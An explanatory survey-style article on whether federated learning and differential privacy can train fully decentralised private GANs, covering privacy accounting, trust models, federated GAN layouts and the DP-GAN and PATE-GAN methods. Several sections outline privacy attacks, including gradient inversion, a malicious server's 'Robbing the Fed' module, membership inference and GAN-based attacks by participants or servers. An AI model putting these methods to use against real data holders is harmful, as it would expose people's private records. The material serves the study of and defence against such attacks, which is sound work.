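# Can federated learning and differential privacy be combined to train fully decentralised private GANs?

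## What would a fully decentralised private GAN be?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces artificial data resembling a set of real data. Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with many separate holders, such as phones or hospitals. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. A fully decentralised private GAN would combine all three. The data holders would together train a network to generate realistic records without pooling the real ones or trusting a central party, and there would be a proven limit on what anyone could learn about an individual.

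Such a system would be useful where records are valuable together but hard to share, such as scans of a rare cancer spread over thirty hospitals. The hospitals could give researchers artificial scans instead, but artificial data are not automatically safe. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of private synthetic data, calls the belief that they are "a common and dangerous misconception", because a generative model can memorise its training data and produce near-copies of real records. Keeping the records at each hospital does not guarantee privacy either, since the messages that hospitals send during training carry traces of the data.

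### The contest inside a GAN

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a random input u into an artificial record G(u). The discriminator D takes a record, real or artificial, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the record is real. Training adjusts both networks against a single score:

min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(u)))]

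Here x is a real record drawn at random and E is the average. The score is high when the discriminator gives real records numbers near 1 and generated records numbers near 0. Training therefore alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the score and adjusting the generator to lower it, by producing records that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. If the generator matched the real distribution exactly, the best possible discriminator would output 1/2 for every record.

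The solution is therefore a balance point between two opposed adjustments, and training often misses it. The networks can oscillate, or the generator can fall into mode collapse, in which it produces only a few kinds of record. Cai, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, a survey of GANs in privacy and security, describe the Wasserstein GAN as a partial remedy for mode collapse. It replaces the discriminator with a critic f, which may output any number:

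min over G, max over f:  E[f(x)] − E[f(G(u))]

The critic's scores for two records may differ by no more than the distance between the records. Under that restriction, the maximum equals the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data. This is the least total effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The Wasserstein distance shrinks smoothly as the generator improves, even when real and generated data barely overlap.

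In both versions, only the discriminator, or critic, takes real records as input. The generator learns about them only through the discriminator's feedback. Most private GANs use this asymmetry.

### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning, the participants that hold private data are called clients. The usual training method is federated averaging, which *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro, 2024) found to be the most common choice among the nearly 100 papers it compared. One round of federated averaging works as follows.

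1. A server sends the current model parameters θ to a group of m clients.
2. Each client i starts from θ and takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data, which brings it to new parameters θᵢ.
3. The client sends back its update, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
4. The server adds the average update to the old model: θ_new = θ + (1/m) · (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ).

The next round starts from θ_new, often with different clients. Many versions give more weight to clients with more data. The method works best when the clients' data are similar. If one hospital sees mostly children and another mostly the elderly, their local models diverge and the average may suit neither hospital. With a GAN, the designer can train the discriminator, the generator or both this way.

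### What differential privacy limits

Let M be the whole randomised training procedure, and let X and X′ be two neighbouring datasets, meaning that they are identical except for one person's data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

If ε and δ were both zero, the output would have the same distribution whether or not the person took part, and nobody could learn anything from it. Larger values loosen the limit. The term δ allows for rare failures. It has to be small because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full, out of n, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise a δ below 1/n, for example 1/n^1.1.

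In a membership inference attack, an observer tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on Alzheimer's patients, confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Suppose the observer starts out 50% sure that it was used. With ε = 1, and leaving δ aside, the published model can multiply the odds by at most e, or about 2.7. The odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 2.7:1, which would make the observer 73% sure. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, gives the definition in terms of error rates. Under that definition, ε = 1 means that an attacker who tolerates a 5% false alarm rate can identify at most 13.6% of the true members.

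At ε = 1, a little can leak. At ε = 10, by the same calculation, the observer can go from 50% to 99.995%, so the guarantee barely limits what the observer can learn. Ponomareva and colleagues report that practitioners regard values under one as strong and values below ten as reasonable. The upper part of that range makes sense only if real attackers do much worse than the definition allows, which is often true but not guaranteed by the mathematics.

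Commercial descriptions can overstate what differential privacy guarantees. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identifying a person in the database will be "impossible". No positive value of ε justifies that word. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues, to help organisations judge such offers.

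### Clipping, noise and the running total

Ordinary training does not satisfy the definition for any useful ε, because one unusual client can move the parameters by any amount. The standard repair has two parts. Each client first shortens its update if it is longer than a clipping bound S:

Δᵢ ← Δᵢ · min(1, S / ‖Δᵢ‖)

An update of length 5S shrinks to length S and keeps its direction. After that, adding or removing one client changes the sum of the updates by at most S. Someone, usually the server, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation z·S to every parameter of the sum. The noise multiplier z is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the most that one client can contribute.

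For a single release with ε below 1, a standard formula gives a sufficient z as √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, z is about 9.7. How much this noise harms training depends heavily on the size of the model. With 1,000 clients and a network of a million parameters, the sum of the clipped updates would have length 1,000·S if all the clients agreed perfectly, while the noise would have length about 9,700·S. Noise from different rounds partly cancels, and better methods of analysis permit a smaller z, but private training still needs very many participants or a small network, and GANs for images are not small.

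Training also takes many rounds, and each one uses up some privacy. If every round is (ε, δ)-private, then k rounds together are at worst (kε, kδ)-private. A sharper result, called advanced composition, puts the total at

ε_total = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

at the price of a total δ of kδ + δ′. For 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives 10, while this formula with δ′ = 10⁻⁵ gives about 1.6. Software known as a privacy accountant does the sum in practice, with methods that are tighter again. It can also take credit for random sampling: if each round draws a random subset of the participants, any one of them was probably absent, and the round costs less.

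The post-processing rule makes the approach workable for GANs. Anything computed from a private result, without going back to the data, is private to the same degree. If the discriminator's training is private and the generator learns only from the discriminator, then the generator and every artificial record it produces are private too. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) bases its federated scheme, DP-FedAvg-GAN, on this rule. The condition about not going back to the data is easy to break, for example by training ten private generators and keeping the one whose output looks most like the real records. *iGRAIL* (2026), a federated generator for hospitals, makes its guarantee explicitly conditional on there being no access to patient records outside the privacy accounting.

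### One record or one person

The definition compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but many papers use a weaker version in which the datasets differ in one record. The difference is large when people contribute more than one record. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a customer who talks repeatedly to a banking assistant. Record-level privacy hides any single conversation, but the model may still memorise the customer's account number because it occurs in all of them. User-level privacy covers everything the customer contributed.

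A record-level guarantee can be converted into a patient-level one, but the result is usually weak. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records, so a patient with 40 scans in a dataset with a record-level ε of 1 has a personal ε of 40. This calculation omits δ, which also grows with k.

The version of privacy a scheme provides depends on where clipping happens. When each client is one person's phone, clipping the client's whole update gives user-level privacy. When each client is a hospital, the same step hides the hospital as a whole. This is more protection than patients need, and it greatly degrades the model because the noise must mask an entire institution's contribution and there may be only a dozen institutions to hide among. Hospitals therefore tend to clip each record's gradient locally, a method called DP-SGD, which gives record-level privacy. Two papers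 that both report ε = 1 may therefore differ in whether they protect a single record, all of a person's data or a whole institution.

Even the definition of neighbouring datasets varies. Some authors define them by adding or removing a record, and others by replacing one. Ponomareva and colleagues treat a guarantee under replacement as about twice as strong for the same ε.

### Trusted server, untrusted server, no server

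Some authors call any system decentralised when the data stay with the clients, even if a company's server runs every round. Others reserve the word for systems with no server. To avoid confusion, we can separate three grades of decentralisation according to whom the clients have to trust.

With a trusted server, the clients clip their updates and send them without adding noise. The server sees each update, sums them, adds noise and publishes the result. The privacy guarantee then holds against everyone except the server and anyone who breaks into it. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro point out that this still requires much less of the clients than handing over their data would. The arrangement is also efficient because the server adds noise only once for the whole group.

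An untrusted server still coordinates the rounds, but the clients assume that it may read whatever they send. The simplest defence is local differential privacy, in which each client adds enough noise to hide its own data before sending anything. This makes the average update noisier. With a trusted server and m clients, the noise in the average is z·S/m. If every client adds its own noise, the noise only partly cancels and the average carries z·S/√m. With 1,000 clients that is about 32 times as much, and matching the noise level of a trusted server with 1,000 clients would take a million clients. Ponomareva and colleagues give the general rule that local privacy needs n² clients where a trusted server needs n. They call user-level local privacy on phones "currently not practical", but think it achievable between organisations that each hold data on many users.

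Cryptography can avoid part of that drawback. In secure aggregation, the clients run a protocol that shows the server only the sum of their updates, so each client needs to add only a small share of the total noise required. If clients drop out mid-round, their shares are missing and the privacy guarantee weakens. Another option is to run the server's work inside a hardware enclave that even its operator cannot inspect, though clients must then trust the hardware and the published code.

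With no server, training is peer-to-peer. Each client keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with a few neighbours. After each exchange, it replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs:

xᵢ ← wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₘxₘ

The weight wᵢⱼ is zero unless i and j are neighbours. *Enhancing Privacy in Decentralized Min-Max Optimization* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be symmetric and each client's weights to sum to 1, so that repeated mixing moves all the copies towards a common average. On a ring of 100 clients, information needs 50 exchanges to reach the opposite side.

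Without a server, no single party can see everything, but there is also no natural place to add noise once to a large sum. Neighbours instead receive individual models every round, and any of them may try to infer private data from those models. Local noise is again the obvious defence. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) describes its simplest form for peers who exchange data points, in which each peer reports the true value with some probability and a random value otherwise. The paper notes that utility falls as privacy rises.

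### The goal as three conditions

A fully decentralised private GAN has to meet three conditions together.

1. The generator is useful. Its records can replace real ones for some stated purpose, for instance training a classifier that then works on real patients.
2. A meaningful (ε, δ) bound holds for the finished generator and for every message that any client sent during training.
3. No party is trusted. The bound on messages holds against any server and against the other clients.

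The clause about messages matters because a generator can be private even if the training that produced it was not. If clients exchange raw updates and somebody adds noise only at the end, a client's neighbours may learn a great deal about its data even though the public learns little. "Meaningful" privacy has no agreed threshold, but given the arithmetic above, a single-digit ε at user level, with δ below one over the number of people, is a fair minimum. An ε near 1 would be far more convincing. Usefulness also depends on how it is measured. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that synthetic images can score well on the usual visual measures and still train a poor classifier, or the reverse.

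It is hard to meet the conditions on privacy, trust and usefulness together. Clients can easily meet the first two by ignoring their data and publishing a generator of random static, which has ε = 0 but is useless. Peers who exchange models without noise need no server and may get a useful GAN, but they have no privacy bound. Allowing a trusted server makes the best-developed private methods available, but drops the condition on trust.

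### Is the problem hard?

Published opinions on this seem to conflict, largely because they concern different degrees of decentralisation. Cai and colleagues wrote that integrating federated learning and differential privacy "is not a hard job" and could make GANs more private. They are right about the mechanics when a server runs the training, since clipping and noise add only a few lines to federated averaging. But they were suggesting future research and had no results for such a GAN. In the same passage, they list the loss of utility from accumulated noise as a defect of differential privacy and ask for studies of whether GANs converge under it.

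Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro are more positive. They write that federated generative models "efficiently satisfy" the definition of differential privacy, and their main table marks half of 24 federated GANs as differentially private. The table has no column for ε, the unit of protection or who adds the noise. Any finite ε satisfies the definition, even 50, so a GAN marked as private could offer almost no protection and require full trust in a server. They also list scaling to large numbers of clients as an open problem.

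Ponomareva and colleagues do record those details for the federated methods in their survey, which include two GANs. Every method with user-level privacy uses the central form, in which the server is trusted, and all those with local privacy protect only single records.

Quan and colleagues call differential privacy for min-max training without a server "largely unexplored". GAN training is a min-max problem, and they give three reasons to expect difficulty. Even slight noise can upset the balance between the minimising and maximising updates and cause oscillations. Uneven data already make the clients' models diverge, and noise hides the signals that would bring them back together. Privacy accounting is also harder when every client adds its own noise and communicates repeatedly. Quan and colleagues propose an algorithm for this setting, but they tested it on logistic regression and a ranking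 task, not on a GAN.

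## How can a GAN be trained across data holders, and what does it leak without noise?

Only a GAN's discriminator reads real records, so the generator and discriminator can be in different places. Training a GAN on several clients' data requires deciding who trains each network and what the parties send each other. These decisions determine what an attacker can learn from the messages.

### One generator and many discriminators

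*MD-GAN* (Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola, 2018) puts a single generator on the server and a discriminator on each client. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The server generates several batches of artificial images and sends two of them to each client.
2. The client trains its discriminator to tell one of these batches from a batch of its own real images.
3. The client runs the other batch through its discriminator and sends the server an error signal for each image.
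4. The server uses the signals from all the clients to update the generator.

The error signal for a generated image x is the derivative of log(1 − D(x)) with respect to each pixel of x. It indicates how to change the image so that the discriminator would score it as more realistic. The server can calculate how each pixel depends on the generator's parameters, so it can compute the generator's update without receiving a discriminator.

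After a set number of passes through its data, each client sends its discriminator to another client chosen at random, because a discriminator that trains for too long on one client's data starts to memorise that data.

In a test with ten clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, each MD-GAN client sent 0.23 MB per exchange with the server, compared with 17.5 MB in a federated version that averaged both networks. But MD-GAN needed 50,000 exchanges and the federated version needed 100, so each MD-GAN client sent about 11.5 GB in total instead of 1.75 GB. Frequent exchanges also weaken privacy, since every message computed from private data adds to the total privacy loss. However, MD-GAN roughly halved the computing work at each client and produced better images on CIFAR-10. Hardy and colleagues gave all clients similar data and assumed that nobody would misbehave.

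### Both networks at every client

*FedGAN* (Rasouli, Sun and Rajagopal, 2020) applies federated averaging to the whole GAN. Each client trains its own generator and discriminator, and every K steps it sends the parameters of both to a server, which averages them across clients.

A larger K means less traffic. Rasouli and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among five clients so that each held only two of its ten classes. Even with K in the thousands, image quality stayed close to that of a system that communicated at every step, although a gap appeared late in training. They proved that the averaged parameters eventually follow the same course as those of a GAN trained on pooled data. The proof assumes, among other things, that the clients' gradients differ by no more than a fixed amount, and the two GANs may still reach different solutions. FedGAN adds no privacy noise. Rasouli and colleagues left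 adding it to future work.

### Sharing only one of the two networks

Some designers share only the generator, reasoning that it never touches real data. In *Federated Generative Privacy* (2019), clients keep their critics (discriminators) and send generator updates through a cryptographic protocol. *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) also keeps the discriminators at the clients, because an attacker might reconstruct images from discriminator gradients. This avoids sending the updates most exposed to real data. But each client's generator learns from a discriminator trained on real records, so its updates still depend on those records.

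Other methods share only the discriminator. In *Federated Split GANs* (2022), the server trains the generator and sends generated images to the clients. The clients train discriminators on these images and their own data, and federated averaging combines the discriminators. Augenstein and colleagues divided the networks in a similar way for DP-FedAvg-GAN.

*PS-FedGAN* (2023) has each client train a complete GAN but send only the discriminator to the server, after every batch. The server uses these discriminators to train a separate generator for each client. It therefore has a model of each client's data, which reveals more than a model of everyone's data combined.

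*UFed-GAN* (2023) tests a similar arrangement against an eavesdropper who intercepts a client's uploads and tries to train a generator from them. The server's generator learned the client's data distribution, while the eavesdropper's, which started from different random parameters, produced nothing useful. This is weak evidence of privacy, because the server still learned the distribution, and an eavesdropper who obtains a discriminator can use it to test whether particular records were in the training data, without training a generator.

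A client can also train a generator alone and send it once, after training. *SGDE* (Lomurno, Archetti and colleagues, 2021) does this with variational autoencoders rather than GANs. This leaves no intermediate messages to protect, but no client's generator learns from the other clients' data.

### Reconstructing records from updates

The traces of private data in a client's updates can be strong enough to reconstruct whole records. In the simplest case an attacker can recover a record exactly. Suppose that a neuron in the first layer of a network computes y = w·x + b, where x is the record, and that the client trains on this one record. If L is the training error, the chain rule gives

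∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) · x  and  ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y.

Dividing the gradient for a weight by the gradient for the bias b gives the input x that the weight multiplies. If the gradient for one pixel's weight is −0.14 and the gradient for b is −0.20, the pixel's value was 0.7.

A discriminator's gradient also contains a contribution from generated images, but this gives little protection against a server that supplied those images and the starting parameters, because the server can compute the images' contribution and subtract it.

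The division fails when b has a zero gradient, and with a batch of records it usually returns a mixture of them. Attackers then turn to optimisation. They start with a random image x̂, compute the gradient that it would have produced, and adjust x̂ to reduce

‖gradient(x̂) − observed gradient‖².

*PPIDSG* (2023) traces this approach from the DLG attack in 2019 to GradInversion in 2021, which could handle larger batches and more complex images. More recent attacks search only among the outputs of a pretrained generator, so that every candidate looks realistic. These attacks need a suitable generator, and *CENSOR* (2025) found only one of them that handled a generator trained on data unlike the victim's.

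Most demonstrations used a single gradient, but clients in federated averaging take many steps on many batches before sending anything. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) tested nine attacks under these more realistic conditions, with 10 or 100 clients, in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*. Many of the attacks could reconstruct good images from simple gradients but did poorly on real federated updates. They report that one attack, Robbing the Fed, still recovered high-quality images, so their abstract's conclusion that no existing attack works in realistic settings is too strong.

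In Robbing the Fed, the server adds an extra module to the front of the model before sending it to clients. Each neuron in the module responds only to images above a certain brightness, and the thresholds rise from one neuron to the next. The server can subtract the gradients of neighbouring neurons to isolate an image whose brightness falls between their thresholds. The module makes the shared model noticeably worse, and clients could find it by inspecting the model. A client that trains on large batches for many steps is fairly safe from a server that only reads ordinary updates, but much less safe from one that alters the model.

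These tests used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about GANs. Researchers are still developing stronger attacks, such as the "verifiable" gradient inversion in *No More Guessing* (2026). Large batches and many local steps make reconstruction harder but do not guarantee a limit on what leaks.

### Inferring membership from the trained networks

A discriminator can reveal who was in the training data even if nobody can reconstruct a record from it. Training raises its score D(x) for the real records in the training data. If it overfits, it scores those records higher than real records outside that data. In the LOGAN attack by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker runs candidate records through the discriminator and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the training data. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that sharing discriminators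 among clients exposes them to this attack.

In MD-GAN, swapping discriminators between clients reduces overfitting, which should weaken the attack, but it also gives each discriminator to another client who could carry out the attack. The server never receives a discriminator, but it chooses the images on which clients compute error signals, so it could include a real record it suspects a client holds. With the usual sigmoid output, the error signal equals −D(x) times the gradient of the discriminator's raw score, so it carries information about D(x), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the record is real.

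Membership inference is also possible without access to the discriminator. An attacker who has only artificial records can train a new GAN on them and use its discriminator as a substitute. The attacker can also check whether the artificial records cluster unusually close to a candidate record, which suggests the generator has memorised it. An attacker with access to the generator can search for the input u whose output G(u) is closest to the candidate. A very close match is evidence of membership, but the evidence is weaker for a typical record, because a good generator could produce something similar without having been trained on it.

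### A participant attacks the others

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed that one participant in training a shared classifier could extract information about another's data without compromising the server. The attacker knew the names of all the classes and used a GAN to find out what the records in the victim's class *a* looked like. The attack repeats four steps during training.

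1. The attacker downloads the shared classifier and uses a copy of it as a discriminator.
2. The attacker trains a private generator to produce images that the classifier assigns to class a.
3. The attacker labels these images as a different class, c, and trains on them.
4. The attacker uploads the resulting update.

The false labels make the shared classifier confuse class a with class c. When the victim next trains, its real images correct the mistake, which forces more detail about class a into the model. The attacker's generator can then use that detail.

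The attack produced recognisable handwritten digits in a test with two participants, even when they exchanged only 10% of their parameters. Hitaj and colleagues also ran it on face photographs with 41 participants. Each of the 40 honest participants held pictures of one person, and the attacker had no real data. The attacker's generator still produced a recognisable likeness of the target.

The attack also worked when the participants added noise for record-level differential privacy, but that noise was very weak, with an ε of 10 or 100 for each of the network's thousands of parameters. When Hitaj and colleagues lowered ε to 0.01 per parameter, the classifier stopped learning and the attack failed. These results do not show that an attacker can defeat a meaningful privacy bound, but they do show why the unit of privacy matters. Record-level privacy can hide any one photograph without hiding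 a face that appears in all of them. Hitaj and colleagues expected user-level privacy to stop the attack, but thought it unclear how to build such a system.

The attack in "Deep Models Under the GAN" recovers a typical member of a class, which is not enough evidence for the paper's claim that federated learning is "fundamentally broken". If a class consists of one person's photographs, the attack produces a likeness of that person, but if the class is "pneumonia", it produces a generic scan. Every participant in a federated GAN expects to receive a generator that can produce generic scans, so producing one does not in itself breach privacy. Privacy is at risk when the output depends noticeably on one person's data.

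### The server attacks a chosen client

A server that sees each client's update separately can single out one client, the victim. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song et al., 2018) demonstrated this with an attack called mGAN-AI, again on a shared classifier. For each client, the server first creates synthetic images that would have produced that client's update. It then trains a GAN whose discriminator tells real images from generated ones, recognises their class, and decides whether they came from the victim or from someone else. This third task pushes the generator towards images characteristic of the victim.

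For the first task, the server also needs some real images of the same general kind, and Wang and colleagues suggest using the test set it would normally keep to check the model. In the passive version of the attack, the server follows the training protocol exactly, so the clients cannot notice it. In the active version, the server sends the victim a separate copy of the model that no other client's data influence.

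Wang and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients. In one experiment, only the victim's handwritten digits were rotated, and the server's generator produced rotated digits. In another, the victim's photographs showed people wearing glasses, while other clients had photographs of some of the same people without them. The generator reproduced the faces with glasses.

They also compared the passive and active attacks with that of Hitaj and colleagues, using 20 clients and the inception score, which is higher for images that are varied and easy to classify. The passive attack scored 1.42, the active attack 1.61 and Hitaj's 1.18. The real photographs scored only 1.55, less than the active attack's images, so the score is weak evidence of how faithfully the generated faces matched the victim's. The generator's reproduction of the rotation and the glasses is clearer evidence.

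Noise that the server adds to the average does not protect participants from the server, because it sees their individual updates first. Secure aggregation would hide those updates from the server, but it would not stop a participant from mounting the kind of attack Hitaj and colleagues describe, which needs only the shared model.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Later work has questioned the assumptions behind both attacks. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) objects that Hitaj and colleagues' method relies on one participant holding labels that no one else has, a situation that becomes unlikely as the number of clients grows. The attacker's influence also shrinks when a server averages many updates. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with 20 clients, the method did not converge. Zhu and colleagues add that the method requires an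 extra output class in the shared model, which a participant could not normally introduce.

mGAN-AI avoids those problems but needs access to individual, unencrypted updates. *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) adds that it works only when the data are mostly homogeneous across clients.

These objections are strongest for a large network of phones. A dozen hospitals would dilute an attacker's update much less, and each might hold kinds of records that the others lack. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes an attack by Huang and Xiang in which a malicious client reconstructed images resembling other clients' medical data. According to the survey, noise or encryption makes it harder for the attacker's generator to learn.

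There is less evidence on federated GANs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) still listed designing attacks on federated GANs as future work, and the attacks by Hitaj, Wang and their colleagues all targeted classifiers. A federated GAN could be easier to attack in one respect, since participants may receive the discriminator and generator that they would otherwise have to build.

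### Which messages need protection?

The layouts expose different messages to different parties:

| Layout | What leaves the client | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| MD-GAN | Error signals; the whole discriminator at each swap | The server; the client that receives the discriminator |
| FedGAN | Parameters of both networks | The server; all clients, through the averages |
| Generator shared | Generator parameters | The server; all clients, through the average |
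| Discriminator shared | Discriminator parameters | The server; any client that receives the average |

In every layout, the finished generator also needs protection against anyone who receives it or its artificial records. In peer-to-peer training, each client needs further protection against the neighbours it exchanges models with.

A client can easily protect too few of these messages. If a FedGAN client adds noise to its discriminator just before sending it, the generator's parameters still need separate protection, because the client trained the generator against the original discriminator. In MD-GAN, adding noise to the error signals does not protect the discriminators that clients swap.

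Secure aggregation suits layouts where the server needs only an average. It fits MD-GAN less well, because the server can use a sum of error signals only if the clients computed them on the same images, and Hardy and colleagues got better results by sending different batches to different clients.

A client can protect all its messages by training its discriminator with differential privacy from the first step. By the post-processing rule, the same guarantee then covers the error signals and generator updates that the client computes from that discriminator.

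## How is a GAN made differentially private when one party holds the data?

Training a discriminator with differential privacy is simplest when one party, such as a hospital, holds all the records. The hospital sees every record, so the guarantee protects patients only against people who later receive the generator. The most common method, DP-GAN (Xie et al., 2018), trains the discriminator with DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. It trains the generator in the ordinary way.

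### Training the discriminator with noise

*Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) gives the method in roughly the following form, where S is the clipping bound and z is the noise multiplier.

1. Draw a batch of real records by including each one independently with probability q. Let the generator produce B artificial records, where B is the average size of the real batch.
2. For each real record x, compute the gradient of −log D(x) with respect to the discriminator's parameters. For each artificial record, compute the gradient of −log(1 − D(x)).
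3. Shorten every gradient longer than S to length S.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation z·S to every entry of the sum, and divide by 2B. Use the result to update the discriminator.
5. After every n_D discriminator updates, generate a new batch and update the generator once, to lower the average of −log D(G(u)).
6. After T discriminator updates, compute ε with a privacy accountant from T, z, q and the chosen δ.

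Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal point out that noise scaled to S, the largest change that one record could cause, may be more than typical records require. This happens when S is much larger than the length of most gradients, but if S is too small, clipping distorts the average gradient.

In their baseline, Bie and colleagues trained on 60,000 images with B = 128, z = 1 and S = 1. This allowed 450,000 discriminator updates at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, using each image about 960 times. Because the discriminator had 1.72 million parameters, the noise in a single update has a length of about 1,300, while the sum of the 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. Training can still work because noise from different updates largely cancels, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions.

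### Why the generator is private too

The noise makes each discriminator update private. Each update depends on the previous one, because the discriminator trains on images from a generator that has already learned from the discriminator's earlier version. The rules for adding up privacy losses hold even when each step depends on the published results of earlier steps, so the whole sequence of discriminators φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_T is (ε, δ)-private.

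The generator's parameters depend only on their random starting values, the random inputs u and this sequence of discriminators. By post-processing, the guarantee therefore also covers the generator and any number of artificial records it produces, even though no noise is added to the generator's updates. The hospital could also publish the discriminator.

The argument fails if real data influence the generator by any other route. For example, a designer might train the generator to match the average features of real images as well as to fool the discriminator. Those averages would then need their own noise and their own share of the privacy budget. Pretraining the discriminator on the private records without noise would also break the guarantee, because the generator would learn from a discriminator that was never private. (GS-WGAN, which adds noise to the signal passing from discriminator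 to generator, does allow such pretraining.)

Real data can also influence the decision about when to stop. Private GANs often get worse late in training, so a designer may be tempted to use the real images to choose among saved generators, which breaks the privacy guarantee. Bie and colleagues faced a similar problem when they wanted to adjust n_D according to the discriminator's accuracy. Measuring accuracy on real images would have used privacy budget, so they measured it only on generated images.

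*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of private image generators, reports a related mistake in how several published methods were evaluated. Researchers had trained classifiers on synthetic images, then used the sensitive test set to choose the best one. This breaks the privacy guarantee for the chosen classifier and inflates its score. Gong and colleagues instead counted each classifier's correct answers on separate validation images, added noise to the counts and chose the classifier with the highest noisy count. At ε = 1, this lowered the reported accuracy by an average of 1.33 percentage points.

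A third kind of failure comes from batch normalisation, a common network layer that rescales each record using the mean and spread of the whole batch. In the discriminator, this layer makes each record affect the gradients of all the others. Clipping still limits the length of each gradient, but removing one record from a batch of 128 could change the other 127 gradients by up to 2S each. The sum could then change by as much as 255S, while the noise is scaled for a change of at most S. Bie and colleagues removed these layers from their networks.

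The accountant can also miscalculate ε if the software selects batches differently from step 1. Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in fixed batches, but calculate ε as if they had used independent random selection. Ponomareva and colleagues cite studies in which the true ε was up to four times the calculated one.

### Teachers that vote

PATE-GAN (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) avoids noisy gradients. It trains many discriminators without noise and adds noise only to their combined votes. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as follows.

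1. The data holder divides the records into separate parts and trains one "teacher" discriminator on each part.
2. The generator produces artificial records, and every teacher votes on whether each one is real.
3. The data holder adds random noise to the vote counts and labels each record according to the noisy majority.
4. A "student" discriminator trains on the artificial records with these labels.
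5. The generator trains against the student, and the process repeats.

Each real record belongs to one part, so it can influence only one teacher and change only one vote on each artificial record. If 90 of 100 teachers vote that an image is artificial, removing one patient's record might change the count to 89 or 91. Noise of a few votes hides that difference and almost never changes the majority. If the teachers split 51 to 49, the noise may well decide the label, but the label then carries little information.

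The student is necessary because the generator needs a gradient to make its images more realistic, and a vote count does not provide one. The student and the generator learn about real data only through the noisy labels, so both are differentially private by post-processing. This guarantee does not extend to the teachers, which the data holder has to keep secret. Each new label uses up some of the privacy budget.

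Dividing the data leaves each teacher with few examples. According to Bie and colleagues, GANs of this type use at least 1,000 teachers. With 1,000 teachers, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits would give each teacher about 60 images, or six of each digit. The student trains only on generated records, so if the generator never produces a certain kind of record, the student cannot learn from the labels that this kind exists.

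G-PATE, a later variant, has no student and instead adds noise to the teachers' combined gradients before passing them to the generator. Such designs are complicated, and several implementations of PATE-GAN contain errors that weaken its privacy guarantee.

Jordon and colleagues found that PATE-GAN always outperformed DP-GAN. Cormode and colleagues think this is probably because PATE-GAN avoids DP-SGD, but experiments with better-tuned DP-GANs suggest a different explanation.

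### Why noise hurts a GAN more than a classifier

Noise pushes a classifier's parameters in random directions, but later updates can correct the errors because the labels are fixed. A generator learns from a discriminator that keeps changing. If noise has left the discriminator unable to tell real images from generated ones, its scores give the generator little information about how to improve an image. In the extreme case, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image, the gradient is zero and the generator learns nothing.

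More often, a noisy discriminator gives some images arbitrarily high scores. The generator then produces more of those images, and the discriminator trains on them in its next updates, so errors spread between the two networks. The noise also upsets the balance between the networks because it slows the discriminator's training but not the generator's.

The noise obscures rare kinds of record the most. Suppose that 1% of the images show an unusual tumour. A batch of 128 contains 1.28 of them on average, so together they can push the discriminator in any one direction by at most about 1.28·S. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of S when z = 1. A kind that makes up half the data can push by up to 64·S, 50 times as much. A consistent push grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. The rare kind would therefore need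 about 2,500 times as many updates to stand out as clearly from the noise. Clipping can add to the problem because it shrinks the longest gradients most, and these tend to come from the records that the discriminator misjudges most.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If only one patient has a certain condition, differential privacy requires the generator to behave almost as it would have without that patient. So if a hospital wants to share scans of a rare cancer, those scans are the hardest of its records to reproduce privately.

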